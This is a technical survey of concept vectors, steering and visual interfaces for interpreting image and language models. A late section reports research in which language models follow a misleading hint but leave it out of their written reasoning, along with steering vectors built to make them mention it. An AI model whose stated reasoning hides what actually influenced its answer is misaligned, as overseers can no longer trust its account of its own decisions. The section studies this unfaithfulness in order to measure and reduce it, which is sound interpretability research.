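These slopes depend on both the generator and the classifiers. If the age classifier associates smooth skin with youth, a direction that only blurs the picture could get a high score for youth. An attribute without a classifier doesn't appear, which is partly why Jeong and colleagues also compare the generator's own activations. An attribute that rises and then falls gets a slope near zero, just like an attribute that doesn't change.

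The third option is to show a person a row of pictures generated at increasing strengths and let them judge the change without a score. They may notice changes that nobody thought to measure. But their judgement depends on the strengths shown, and a gradient describes only the effect of a very small step. The person in a portrait might smile slightly more at a strength of 1 and become a different person at 5. A careful display would therefore state the strength and what any reported score measures.

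### Subtracting one average from another

A simpler way to get a vector is to average the activations of examples with the concept, average those of examples without it, and subtract. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, did this for a diffusion model of faces:

1. Generate many faces and save the activations $q$ from the middle of the network.
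2. Score each face with an existing classifier for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses.
3. For each attribute, take the $n$ faces with the highest scores and the $n$ with the lowest.
4. Compute

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(q_i^{+} - q_i^{-}\big).$$

The difference of means and the CAV can point in different directions even when computed from the same examples. Suppose smiling raises the first of two activation values by 1 and doesn't affect the second, while lighting moves both values together, with a correlation of 0.9 and equal spread. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, -0.9)$, because subtracting the second value cancels much of the lighting. These weights are better for detecting a smile, but adding them to an activation would lower the second value almost as much as it raised the first, and smiling doesn't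 change the second value. The difference of means is therefore the better choice for a slider here, provided the two groups have the same average lighting.

Often the groups differ in other ways too. Many of the faces with glasses may belong to older people, so a "glasses" vector also adds age. Haas and colleagues remove the overlap by projection. If $v_1$ stands for glasses and $v_2$ for age, the corrected vector is

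$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2.$$

They scored the edited faces with CLIP. Their original glasses vector raised the age score by 0.68 and the glasses score by 0.32. After projection, the age effect fell to 0.13 and the glasses effect rose to 0.38, but the effect on the hat score also rose, from 0.14 to 0.36. Making two vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that their effects on the picture are separate, because the rest of the network isn't linear.

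For a language model, the examples can be pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same question with an instruction to answer formally in one and casually in the other. The developer records an activation for each prompt, usually at the last token or averaged over the answer, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Because both groups use the same questions, the effect of topic largely cancels out. To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of this difference to the running vector $h$ at the same layer as the model generates text.

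### Finding directions without examples

Both methods so far start with a concept someone already has in mind. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, instead looked for the directions in which a GAN varies most and named them afterwards. PCA on the random input $z$ would be useless, since $z$ varies equally in every direction. But StyleGAN first passes $z$ through a small network $M$, and the resulting vector $w = M(z)$ varies more in some directions than in others. The procedure is short:

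1. Draw thousands of random vectors $z$ and compute $w$ for each.
2. Run PCA on the $w$ vectors. The main directions become the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Change an image by setting $w' = w + Vx$, where each entry of $x$ is the position of one slider.
4. Move a slider, see what changes, and give it a name.

BigGAN, another image generator, has no $w$, so Härkönen and colleagues run PCA on an early layer's activations. They then have to find a matching direction $u$ in the latent space. If $x_j$ is image $j$'s coordinate on a component and $z_j$ is its latent vector, they choose the $u$ that minimises

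$$\sum_j \|u\,x_j - z_j\|^2.$$

The solution is $u = \sum_j x_j z_j / \sum_j x_j^2$, an average of the latent vectors weighted by their coordinates. This is the best straight-line fit, but moving along $u$ may also affect other components.

The components often mix several concepts. In StyleGAN2 trained on portraits, the second component turned the head and also changed gender. StyleGAN2 receives $w$ separately at every layer, and applying the component only to the first three layers turned the head with fewer other changes. The GANSpace interface therefore lets users name each slider and choose the range of layers it affects, so the finished control depends partly on the user's judgment. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) reports less mixing with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent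 directions instead of those with the most variance.

Haas and colleagues applied PCA to diffusion models too. They computed the components separately at each denoising step, then combined the first components from all steps into one edit, the second components into another, and so on. This requires the components to correspond across steps. PCA leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, so unless someone aligns the signs, an edit could turn a head left at one step and right at the next.

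Their PCA directions mostly changed the whole face, as with pose or age, and missed local changes such as closing the eyes. To find those, they started from one image and looked for the small changes to its middle activation $h$ that would most alter the network's noise estimate $\epsilon$. These are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian $\partial\epsilon/\partial h$, the table of how each output value responds to each activation value. A user can also mark the eyes with a mask to find the directions that change that area most. The directions found from one image also worked on other faces. Like PCA, the method doesn't label its directions, so a person has to work out what they do.

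### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions at once. For an activation $h$, it computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features so that only a few are active for any one activation. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the model's activations, and $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. To steer the model, a developer adds a multiple of a feature's column to $h$.

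There are usually far more features than numbers in $h$, so the penalty is needed to choose between many possible descriptions. For example, three features in a plane might have directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. These directions sum to zero, so feature strengths of $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$ give the same activation. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, simpler description. However, the activation doesn't show whether the model used one feature or three.

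A developer also has to choose $\lambda$, the number of features and the layer, and different choices can split a concept or merge it with others. With a high penalty, one feature might respond to all greetings, while a larger autoencoder might have separate features for "hello" in emails and in novels. As with PCA, someone names each feature afterwards, based on the texts or images that activate it most strongly.

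### Where people use these vectors

Researchers still often test new displays on GAN latents. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still presents the GANSpace procedure, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a new interface for StyleGAN2 in *LatentGandr*.

Most of this work on diffusion models uses the middle layer of the U-Net, the network that estimates the noise in many image generators. A U-Net compresses the noisy image through a series of layers, then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed using the narrow middle layer for editing and called its activations h-space. In Haas and colleagues' model, an image has 196,608 values and the middle layer has 32,768. The activations differ between denoising steps, so a complete "smile" vector contains a separate vector for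 each step.

When Haas and colleagues swapped the activations of the middle layer (h-space) between two faces, gender and other high-level features were swapped but each image kept its own background. A slider that works in h-space may therefore have little control over what is behind the person.

*FLUID* (2025) uses h-space to disguise the identity of a face in a real photograph. It uses a diffusion model rather than a GAN because it is hard to find a GAN latent that accurately reproduces a real photo, whereas a deterministic diffusion sampler can run backwards from the photo to its starting noise. Following Kwon and colleagues, it applies the edit only to the predicted clean image and uses the unedited noise estimate for the rest of the sampling step. Haas and colleagues edit both parts, which halves the number of network passes but weakens the effect. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) adds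 h-space vectors to a latent diffusion model to imitate an artist's style.

Li and colleagues describe the latent spaces of diffusion models as generally less interpretable than those of GANs. This seems truer of the starting noise than of the middle layer (h-space). Haas and colleagues needed only a few labelled examples to find a stable "smile" direction in h-space, but more than 200 to find a similar one in the starting noise. They found the principal components less interpretable for churches and bedrooms than for aligned faces, so a method that works on portraits may not work on other subjects.

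Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a transformer instead of a U-Net. A transformer divides the image into patches and keeps one vector per patch through every layer, so it has no narrow middle. The developer has to choose a layer and decide how to handle the patch vectors. Averaging them gives a single "smile" vector, but adding it to every patch also changes the background. Difference of means, PCA and sparse autoencoders still work in principle, because they need only activations.

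In language models, sparse autoencoders are in active use, for example in the 2026 experiment on chains of thought described earlier.

### Sliders and image grids

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) tested the most common display, a stack of sliders. The user moves up to ten sliders to turn a starting face into a target face. The sliders have no names and control the leading principal components of StyleGAN2's $w$ vectors, in order. In the "filmstrip" version, each slider also has five small previews of the face at different slider positions.

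The previews show the actual result for the current face. If one slider makes the hair blond, every other slider's previews must show blond hair too, so the system recalculates them all after each movement. With ten sliders, it generates 50 previews as well as the main image, and a slider turns grey while its previews are out of date. Dang and colleagues considered a fixed illustration for each slider, such as a row of hair colours, but this would be accurate only if the slider always had the same effect. The recalculated previews don't depend on that, although five pictures can still miss an abrupt change between two of them.

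*Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI* (Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, 2025) presents a similar display for medical images. It uses a β-VAE, a VAE trained with a heavier penalty term to encourage each latent dimension to capture a separate feature. Each row of a grid shows how the image changes along one dimension, and the user clicks on a picture to move to that point. Colour images need many dimensions, so the interface ranks the dimensions with a measure based on SSIM and shows only the top ones. A dimension that changes a small but medically important part of a cell could rank low and never appear.

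LatentGandr starts from the observation that PCA can fit a curved set of latent vectors badly. If the vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, PCA needs two axes, and the plane they span includes the empty centre, where the model may produce strange images. A short arc of 0.4 radians, however, stays within 0.02 of a straight line. Li and colleagues therefore compute separate sliders for each neighbourhood:

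1. Around sample points, measure how the spread in each direction grows as the neighbourhood gets larger. Steady growth indicates real variation, quadratic growth indicates curvature, and little growth indicates noise.
2. Use the result to choose a radius, then cover the data with overlapping balls of that size.
3. Run PCA separately inside each ball.
4. Generate images along the local components, two at a time, to make square grids.

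The user sees a map of thumbnails, each made from the average vector of one neighbourhood. Clicking a thumbnail opens its image grids, and moving across a grid changes two components at once. In the version Li and colleagues tested with users, four grids replaced eight sliders. On pictures of wild animals, six local components fitted the data better than eight global ones.

The layout algorithm pulls neighbourhoods together on the map if they share data points and pushes all neighbourhoods apart, but the display hides the links between them to reduce clutter. Two thumbnails can therefore end up side by side without sharing any data points. The local components also differ between neighbourhoods, so the first grid might control fur colour for one group of lions and head position for another.

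### Drawing your own axis

In *Latent Space Cartography* (Liu, Jun and colleagues, 2019), the user defines the vector. With a VAE trained on emoji, for example, a user could choose a group of smiling faces and a group of frowning ones. The system computes a vector between the two concepts and projects the emoji onto it, using the vector as the horizontal axis and adding a second axis at right angles. Horizontal position therefore has a definite meaning, which it lacks in a t-SNE or UMAP plot. The user can then generate images along the vector, or add it to other emoji to see whether they smile too. Of the 54 papers on generative models that Liu and colleagues surveyed, only three tested a vector by adding it to other examples, while 31 showed sample outputs.

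This kind of projection needs a control, because two random groups can look perfectly separated. Suppose the latent vectors have $d$ independent values with a standard deviation of 1, and each group contains $n$ of them. The distance between the two group averages is then about

$$\sqrt{2d/n}.$$

With 512 dimensions and 20 examples per group, the averages of two groups with no real difference between them would be about 7 standard deviations apart. The axis passes through both averages, so the plot shows the groups separated by that distance, but new examples from the same groups would overlap completely. A fair plot should therefore show only examples that were not used to define the axis, as Kim and colleagues did when they sorted pictures by a CAV. Liu and colleagues' system includes visual and statistical ways to assess a vector's uncertainty.

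### Comparing hundreds of directions

Automatic methods can produce hundreds of unlabelled directions, too many to give each one a slider. *Concept Lens* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2024) arranges them in a grid, with latent vectors in rows and directions in columns. Each cell shows the image produced by applying one direction to one latent vector. With 500 of each, there are 250,000 possible images. Trees along the top and side group similar directions and similar images, so the user can open one branch at a time.

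The system treats two directions as similar if they have similar effects. For directions $d_j$ and $d_k$, it calculates

$$D(d_j,d_k)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|F(w_n+\alpha d_j)-F(w_n+\alpha d_k)\big\|,$$

where the $w_n$ are latent vectors, $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit and $F$ describes the generated image as a list of features. This is a sensible choice, since two directions can point different ways in latent space and still produce the same change in the picture.

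Colours in the trees show how large and how consistent the edits are. For each edit, the system measures how far the image moves from the original, $\|F(w)-F(w+\alpha d)\|$. Blue means a large average distance with little variation, purple means a large average distance with a lot of variation, and red means small edits with little variation.

But distance doesn't measure the kind of change. If a direction closes the eyes of one cat and opens the mouth of another, and both images move a distance of 2, the variation is zero and the direction looks perfectly consistent. Jeong and colleagues call the measure a proxy for consistent meaning, and users can check the images underneath. Comparing the feature changes themselves would reveal the difference. For example, $F(w+\alpha d)-F(w)$ could be averaged across images before taking its length, so that changes in different directions partly cancel.

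### Labels written by a language model

LatentExplainer shows the user a multimodal language model's label for a row of images, rather than a control. For a VAE, the row contains five images, made by changing one latent dimension from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5. For models designed to keep their dimensions separate, LatentExplainer generates a second row by changing another dimension and gives both rows to the language model. It calculates the average similarity between pairs of the model's answers to decide whether they agree. If the average is at least 0.2617, the user sees the answer most similar to the others.

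The similarity score measures whether the language model gives consistent answers, but these can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold to match the judgements of three annotators, who marked whether each row had a clear pattern.

The instructions are more of a problem because they include the statement that the two rows "show the same pattern of change despite other variations". That would be true if the dimensions were fully separate, but a user may want to find out whether it is. For one diffusion model of faces, GPT-4o's descriptions scored 18.49 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human descriptions, and 0.19 when Zhu and colleagues removed this part of the instructions. The annotators who wrote the human descriptions had seen the same statement, so we can't tell from the score whether the pattern was really there. A useful control would be to pair rows made from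 two unrelated dimensions and see how often the system still reports a shared pattern.

### Browsers for sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders need a different display because they can have tens of thousands of features. Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each feature its own page. The page shows a short label, passages of text with the tokens shaded by how strongly they activate the feature, a histogram of activation strengths, and lists of the tokens the feature makes more or less likely.

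The shading shows the value of $f_i$ at each token. The token lists usually come from multiplying the feature's column of $W_d$ by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. This skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it is most informative for features near the end of the model. A feature in an early layer may mainly affect what later layers do, so its list can look like random words.

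A language model typically writes a feature's label after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly, which may be unrepresentative. Suppose a feature reaches a strength of 10 on mentions of bridges but is active far more often, at a strength of 2, on many kinds of travel writing. The label will probably be "bridges", although most of the feature's activity has nothing to do with bridges. Showing passages from across the range of strengths, along with similar passages where the feature is inactive, would make the mistake much easier to spot.

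## Does a concept vector mark something the model uses?

A "smile" vector can support three different claims about an image generator. The first is that smiling can be read from the activations, because smiling faces score higher along the vector than other faces. The second is that adding the vector steers the model, so that a neutral face starts to smile. The third is that the model relies on the vector, meaning that faces generated without adding it smile because of what their activations contain in that direction. A display of scores is evidence for the first claim, and a slider that adds the vector is evidence for the second. Neither shows that the model relies on the vector, which is usually what people want to know when they ask how a model works.

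### Reading, steering and relying

Suppose a tiny model has two activation values and the output

$$y = h_1 + \max(0,\; h_2 - 10).$$

For every face, $h_2$ is 1 if the person is smiling and 0 otherwise, so reading along the direction $(0, 1)$ identifies every smile. Adding 20 to $h_2$ raises the output by at least 10. But $h_2$ stays far below 10 for ordinary faces, so the model doesn't normally use this direction, and replacing $h_2$ with 0 leaves the output unchanged.

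Large networks can easily hold information that they don't use for a particular task. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a résumé-screening model, which may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. An auditor who reads gender from the activations with high accuracy knows that the information is available, but the model might still give the same score to a man and a woman with identical careers.

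A reading test can also fail when the network is able to detect the concept. Suppose two activation values are equal when a concept is present (both +1 or both −1) and opposite when it is absent. The examples with the concept and those without it both average $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means is zero, and no linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right. A network could still detect the concept perfectly by multiplying the two values.

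To show that a model relies on a concept, an experimenter has to start from an ordinary activation, change the concept by about as much as it varies between ordinary inputs, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

### Why a classifier can pick the wrong direction

As the earlier example of smiles and lighting suggested, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose smiling shifts the average activation by $\delta = (1, 0)$, and everything else about a portrait adds noise with a variance of 1 in each value and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which is correct. The best linear classifier has the weights

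$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

which point 39 degrees away from the true shift.

These weights are the right choice for telling the two groups apart. Along $(1, 0)$, the groups are one standard deviation apart, and a threshold halfway between them sorts about 69% of faces correctly. Along $(1, -0.8)$, the shift is still 1, but the noise variance falls to $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$. The groups are then 1.67 standard deviations apart, and a halfway threshold sorts about 80% of faces correctly.

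Using the classifier's vector to measure sensitivity can give the wrong answer. Suppose an output depends only on the second activation value, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$. Smiling doesn't shift that value, so it has no effect on the output, and the difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The classifier's vector, scaled to length 1, is $(0.78, -0.62)$ and gives a sensitivity of −0.62. A display based on this vector would show smiling lowering the output in every image, and collecting more examples wouldn't correct the error.

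Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Navigating Neural Space* with a model designed to ignore a concept. As they rotated the direction of the noise, the sensitivity measured with a classifier's vector rose and fell, although the model did not change. The sensitivity measured with their "pattern-based" vector, which is the difference of means for a yes-or-no concept, stayed at zero.

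They then tested real networks, using concepts whose true directions were known. They added timestamps to photos of skin lesions and extra brightness to X-rays of children's hands, and they generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. For each image, the true direction is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image-classification network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was on all three datasets. The classifier's vector separated the two groups better, as in the example above.

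Pahde and colleagues defined the true direction as a difference between activations with and without the concept. This partly explains the result, because the difference of means was likely to match that direction well. The definition is still the right standard for a slider, because the user wants to know what adding the concept does.

The birds provided a more independent test. Each class had only one defining part and the rest were random, so a network that recognised the classes had to use that part, and the part's TCAV score should have been as far as possible from 0.5. With the difference of means, the score reached that maximum distance in all three networks tested. With the classifiers' vectors, it did so in ResNet18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. In some pictures where the wing defined the class, noise in the vector even made VGG16's sensitivity to wings negative.

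Other researchers have found much less disagreement between the methods. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report that the methods they compared gave very similar vectors. One possible reason is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that most such classifiers include. For ridge regression, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ changes the weights in the worked example to

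$$w \propto \left(1,\; -\frac{0.8}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

The error shrinks from 39 degrees without a penalty to 22 degrees at $\lambda = 1$ and 5 degrees at $\lambda = 9$. Two tools that both offer a "linear classifier CAV" could therefore give different vectors because of a penalty setting that neither displays. Pahde and colleagues also found that rescaling the activations before fitting the classifier brought its vector closer to the true direction, though the difference of means was still better.

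The classifier's vector is still useful if each concept has separate directions for reading and writing. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) describes the activation of an image patch as $x = \alpha s + \beta d$, where $s$ is the direction in which the network writes the concept, $\alpha$ is the concept's strength, and $\beta d$ is unrelated content. A reading direction $w$ with $w\cdot s = 1$ and $w\cdot d = 0$ recovers $\alpha$ exactly. This direction can show where in a picture the network represents a boat, but not whether the prediction depends on boats.

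Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore learn the two directions together. If $r$ is the direction that raises a class's score, the concept's contribution in a patch is roughly

$$(r\cdot s)\,(w\cdot x).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the class responds to the concept, and the second measures how much of the concept is in this patch. If the class score rises by 2 per unit of "boat" and a patch contains 3 units, "boat" contributes 6. If $r\cdot s$ is zero, the contribution is zero, even if "boat" can be read clearly.

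### How much the vector depends on the comparison pictures

A CAV also depends on which random pictures someone compares the concept with. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another for the same model and concept, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. They kept the concept examples fixed and studied how the vector varies with the number $N$ of random pictures.

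The vector's variance falls roughly as $1/N$. For the difference of means, this is because the concept group's average doesn't change between runs, and the average of $N$ independent examples has a variance of $V/N$, where $V$ is the total variance of a single example. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the same rate holds for logistic regression under conditions they consider mild. They confirmed it by computing 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, ten times over. The pattern held for image classifiers, a small network that predicts income, the language model SmolLM2, and the vision layers of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images.

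A stable vector can still be wrong, because the concept pictures are also a sample. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent values with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept's true shift has length 10. An average over 50 concept pictures has a random error of length about 9. Even with unlimited random pictures, the vector's cosine with the true shift would be only about 0.74, and every run with the same 50 concept pictures would give the same vector. Many public concept sets are about this size. Wenkmann and Garreau give an average of 50 examples per concept for Broden, a widely used collection. They also cite earlier work in which different picture sets for the same concept gave vectors with low cosine similarity.

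In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of TCAV scores stayed about the same as $N$ grew, even though the vectors became steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to examples whose sensitivity is close to zero, because the score counts only the sign. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photos have clearly positive sensitivity to "striped", and the other 40 share a gradient perpendicular to the vector the method converges to. Any small error in the vector then makes those 40 sensitivities all positive or all negative, with equal probability. The score is either 1.0 or 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, however small the error is.

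Averaging over runs fixes the instability, and with 25 independent runs the standard deviation in this example falls to 0.04. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random examples for TCAV scores, and a single difference of means with as many examples as possible for steering. But the averaged score would be a stable 0.8 even though only 60 photos respond to the concept at all. The sensitivities converge as $N$ grows, so showing their sizes would be more informative than showing the share that are positive.

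### Random vectors and untrained networks

Concept vectors can appear to work well even when they have no meaning, so a classifier's high accuracy does not prove that its concepts are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that score an image along a set of concept vectors, such as "striped" and "red", and predict its class from those scores alone. With random vectors on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of vectors, and learned concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

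An example with two activation values shows why. If the random vectors are $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ and an image scores 5 on both, its activation must be $(1, 2)$. The final classifier can therefore recover the activation from the scores and ignore their labels. Real activations have many more values, but they often vary in relatively few directions, so a moderate number of random scores can preserve most of the information the classifier needs.

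The result shows that accurate predictions from concept scores are weak evidence that the labels are right. It concerns classifiers, though, and doesn't show that the concept vectors in a generator are meaningless.

To test the labels directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images, each showing one object of known shape, colour and texture. For each way of obtaining the concept vectors, the table gives the vectors' average cosine similarity to the true directions, their accuracy in detecting the concepts, and the accuracy of a final classifier that sorted the objects into 36 classes. The classifier was either trained on the concept scores or followed the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

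| Source of the concept vectors | Cosine with true direction | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned rule | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled images of the same kind | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visually different images | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Same kind of images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Same kind of images, labelled by an object detector | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

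In the first row, where the examples were suitable and correctly labelled, the method found almost exactly the right directions. In the second and fourth rows, the failure was visible only with the correct rule, not with the learned one. Random guessing would give about 0.03.

The vectors in the third row detected the concepts almost perfectly, although they were nearly at right angles to the true directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues count these vectors as faithful because they define faithfulness as predicting the right concepts. That definition only covers reading a concept from the activation, so someone who used such a vector as a slider might move the activation in a direction that has little to do with the concept.

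They also offer a check that needs no concept labels for the images of interest. They train a classifier on the activations to distinguish those images from the ones that supplied the concept. The more easily the classifier separates the two sets, the less the vector should be trusted. In their experiments, this measure correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9. The designer of a "smile" slider could use the same check to compare the example photos with the generator's own portraits.

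Sparse autoencoders need a different control. Their features often look convincing because each is active on a recognisable set of words, but an autoencoder can find features like that in an untrained language model too. An untrained model already gives every token its own random vector, and part of that vector remains in later layers because each layer only adds to the running vector. With 4,096 values per vector, even the closest of 50,000 other tokens would almost certainly have a cosine similarity below 0.1 with "bridge". A feature that points along the vector for "bridge" will therefore be active on that word and hardly any other. It could accurately be labelled "bridges" even though the model has learned nothing about them.

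A fair test is to train a second autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights and label its features in the same way. Features that respond to both "bridge" and "viaduct" are better evidence of learning than features that detect a single word, because nothing in an untrained model makes the vectors for those two tokens similar.

A random direction is a weak control for steering and ablation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it carries on average only 1/4,096 of the total variance, while activations often vary much more along a concept vector. Removing the concept vector may therefore disrupt the output more just because it removes more variance. A stronger control would be a vector for an unrelated concept, or one computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, with the change to the activations scaled to the same size.

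### One direction across many images

A direction can work on most images but fail on a recognisable group. Jeong and colleagues looked for such cases with Concept Lens, the grid of edited images described earlier. For most experiments, they sampled 400 latent vectors from StyleGAN2 and computed 400 directions from the generator's weights, without using labels.

One direction closed the eyes of most cats but not of kittens. Jeong and colleagues found that kittens in the image collection usually had their eyes open. This suggests that the edit's effect depends on the generator's training as well as the direction. A generator trained on few images of kittens with closed eyes may have no direction that produces one. In another group of cats, the same edit also opened the mouth. Jeong and colleagues suspect a bias in the collection, which may have contained many orange-and-white Maine Coons with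 open mouths.

Other directions were much more consistent. Across one group of animal faces, one set of directions reliably produced leopards, while another mixed foxes with changes in colour. Jeong and colleagues also regrouped the directions by their effect on only the portraits of women with glasses, and found a group that removed the glasses and left most of the face unchanged. These directions had been scattered across the original overview, which averaged their effects over all faces.

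Jeong and colleagues picked these examples with their own tool, which they had not yet tested with other users, so the examples don't show how common consistent directions are. They do show how an average can hide a failure. If a slider closes the eyes of 90% of cats but does nothing to the rest, such as kittens, the average change still looks large.

### Adding and subtracting concepts in multimodal models

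In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested steering on six language models that accept images. For each concept, they computed the difference of means over 100 pairs of images, such as the same scene with and without a cat, and added it while the model answered questions about other images. A trial succeeded if the answer named the added concept.

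Success depended heavily on the kind of concept. Averaged over the six models, it was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. It reached 90% for emotions in Gemma3-4B. Each model's figure comes from its best layer, so steering at an arbitrary layer should be less successful. The choice of layer matters most for objects, where the effect was concentrated in a few layers.

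The strength of the push also matters. At five times the normal strength, answers became closer in meaning to the added concept, but success fell sharply in the last layers. Deng and colleagues think the vector then overwhelms the information needed to write coherent text. A slider that stops at a moderate strength may therefore look more reliable than one that goes further, even if both use the same vector.

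When Deng and colleagues subtracted an object's vector instead, the models mentioned the object much less often, although it was still in the picture. They take this as proof that the models depend on the representation. Subtracting the vector is better evidence of this than adding it, because subtraction acts on a concept that is already present. But it can subtract too much. If the activation for a picture of a small cat is 0.3 along the cat vector, subtracting a full unit leaves −0.7, a value that may not occur for any real picture. The model might then fail to mention the cat because the activation is unusual. Subtracting a dog vector of the same length would help to show whether the cause is the unusual activation or the loss of the cat representation.

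A second measurement seemed to contradict the first. As mentions of the object fell, the measured boost to its token rose to between $10^6$ and $10^8$. Deng and colleagues suggest that later parts of the model compensate by drawing more on the image, though they acknowledge that they inferred this from the interventions rather than observing it directly. A simpler explanation may be that the measure is a ratio of probabilities, as values this large suggest. A token whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ becomes ten million times more likely but will still almost never appear.

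Deng and colleagues also made a vector for auxiliary lines, the extra lines that people draw to solve geometry problems. Adding it changed how the models described a figure, making words such as "parallel" more likely but not words such as "connect" or "extend". Accuracy barely changed, rising by only 1.6% in the best model. They conclude that the models perceive the lines without using them to reason. But the vector came from pairs of pictures with and without finished lines, so it may represent only how such lines look. A different vector might represent the decision to draw one.

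### Steering a model to mention a hint

A vector's effect can also depend on the model and the questions. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. The researchers took the difference in mean activations between runs that mentioned the hint and runs that didn't, and added it while the model wrote.

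This worked reliably in only one of three models, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor's hint, the share of its runs that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general-knowledge questions), 10 on BBH (reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (hard science questions). The share barely changed in Gemma-3 4B. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the effect was small and mostly limited to GPQA.

The results on Gemma-3 12B are good evidence that the vector's effect doesn't depend on the particular examples used to make it. On GPQA, a vector made with one kind of hint worked about as well on a second kind as a vector made with that second kind. Vectors also transferred between sets of questions. On MMLU, four ways of constructing the vector, including one that used fixed templates instead of the model's own answers, gave increases between 24 and 28 points.

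The results also suggest that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Three of the four hint vectors in Gemma-3 12B had cosines between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another, far above chance. The fourth, made from BBH and taken from an early layer, worked on other questions even though it did not point in a similar direction to the vectors made from those questions. A display with a single arrow labelled "mentions the hint" would suggest that only one such direction exists.

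Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect from the activations whether the model mentioned the hint, and compared the classifier's accuracy with the effect of steering. Across the four kinds of hint on GPQA, they found no relationship in any of the three models. Four points per model are too few to rule one out, but high accuracy clearly didn't guarantee that steering would work.

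A model can mention a hint more often without reasoning more honestly, so Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often it chose the suggested answer. The results on MMLU are encouraging, because steering raised this rate only slightly, from 32% to 35%, and cut the share of those choices that didn't mention the hint from 31% to 5%.

The same figures show that most of the extra mentions came from runs that did not choose the suggested answer. Mentions rose by about 27 points overall. Runs that chose the suggested answer and mentioned the hint account for 11 of those points, rising from about 22% of all runs ($0.32 \times 0.69$) to 33% ($0.35 \times 0.95$), and runs that chose a different answer account for the other 16. Some of the mentions in that second group may be accurate, for example if the model considered the hint and rejected it. Others may describe an influence the hint did not have.

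### Testing what the model relies on

Removing a direction tests a model's reliance on it more directly than adding it does, and the results vary greatly between models. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar activations from a model's last layer into concepts, removed the direction for the concept assigned to an input, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. On AG News, where models sort news stories by topic, the change was 0.73 for RoBERTa, an older model with extra training for the task. It was 0.20 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.03 for Llama-2-7B, which received only a prompt.

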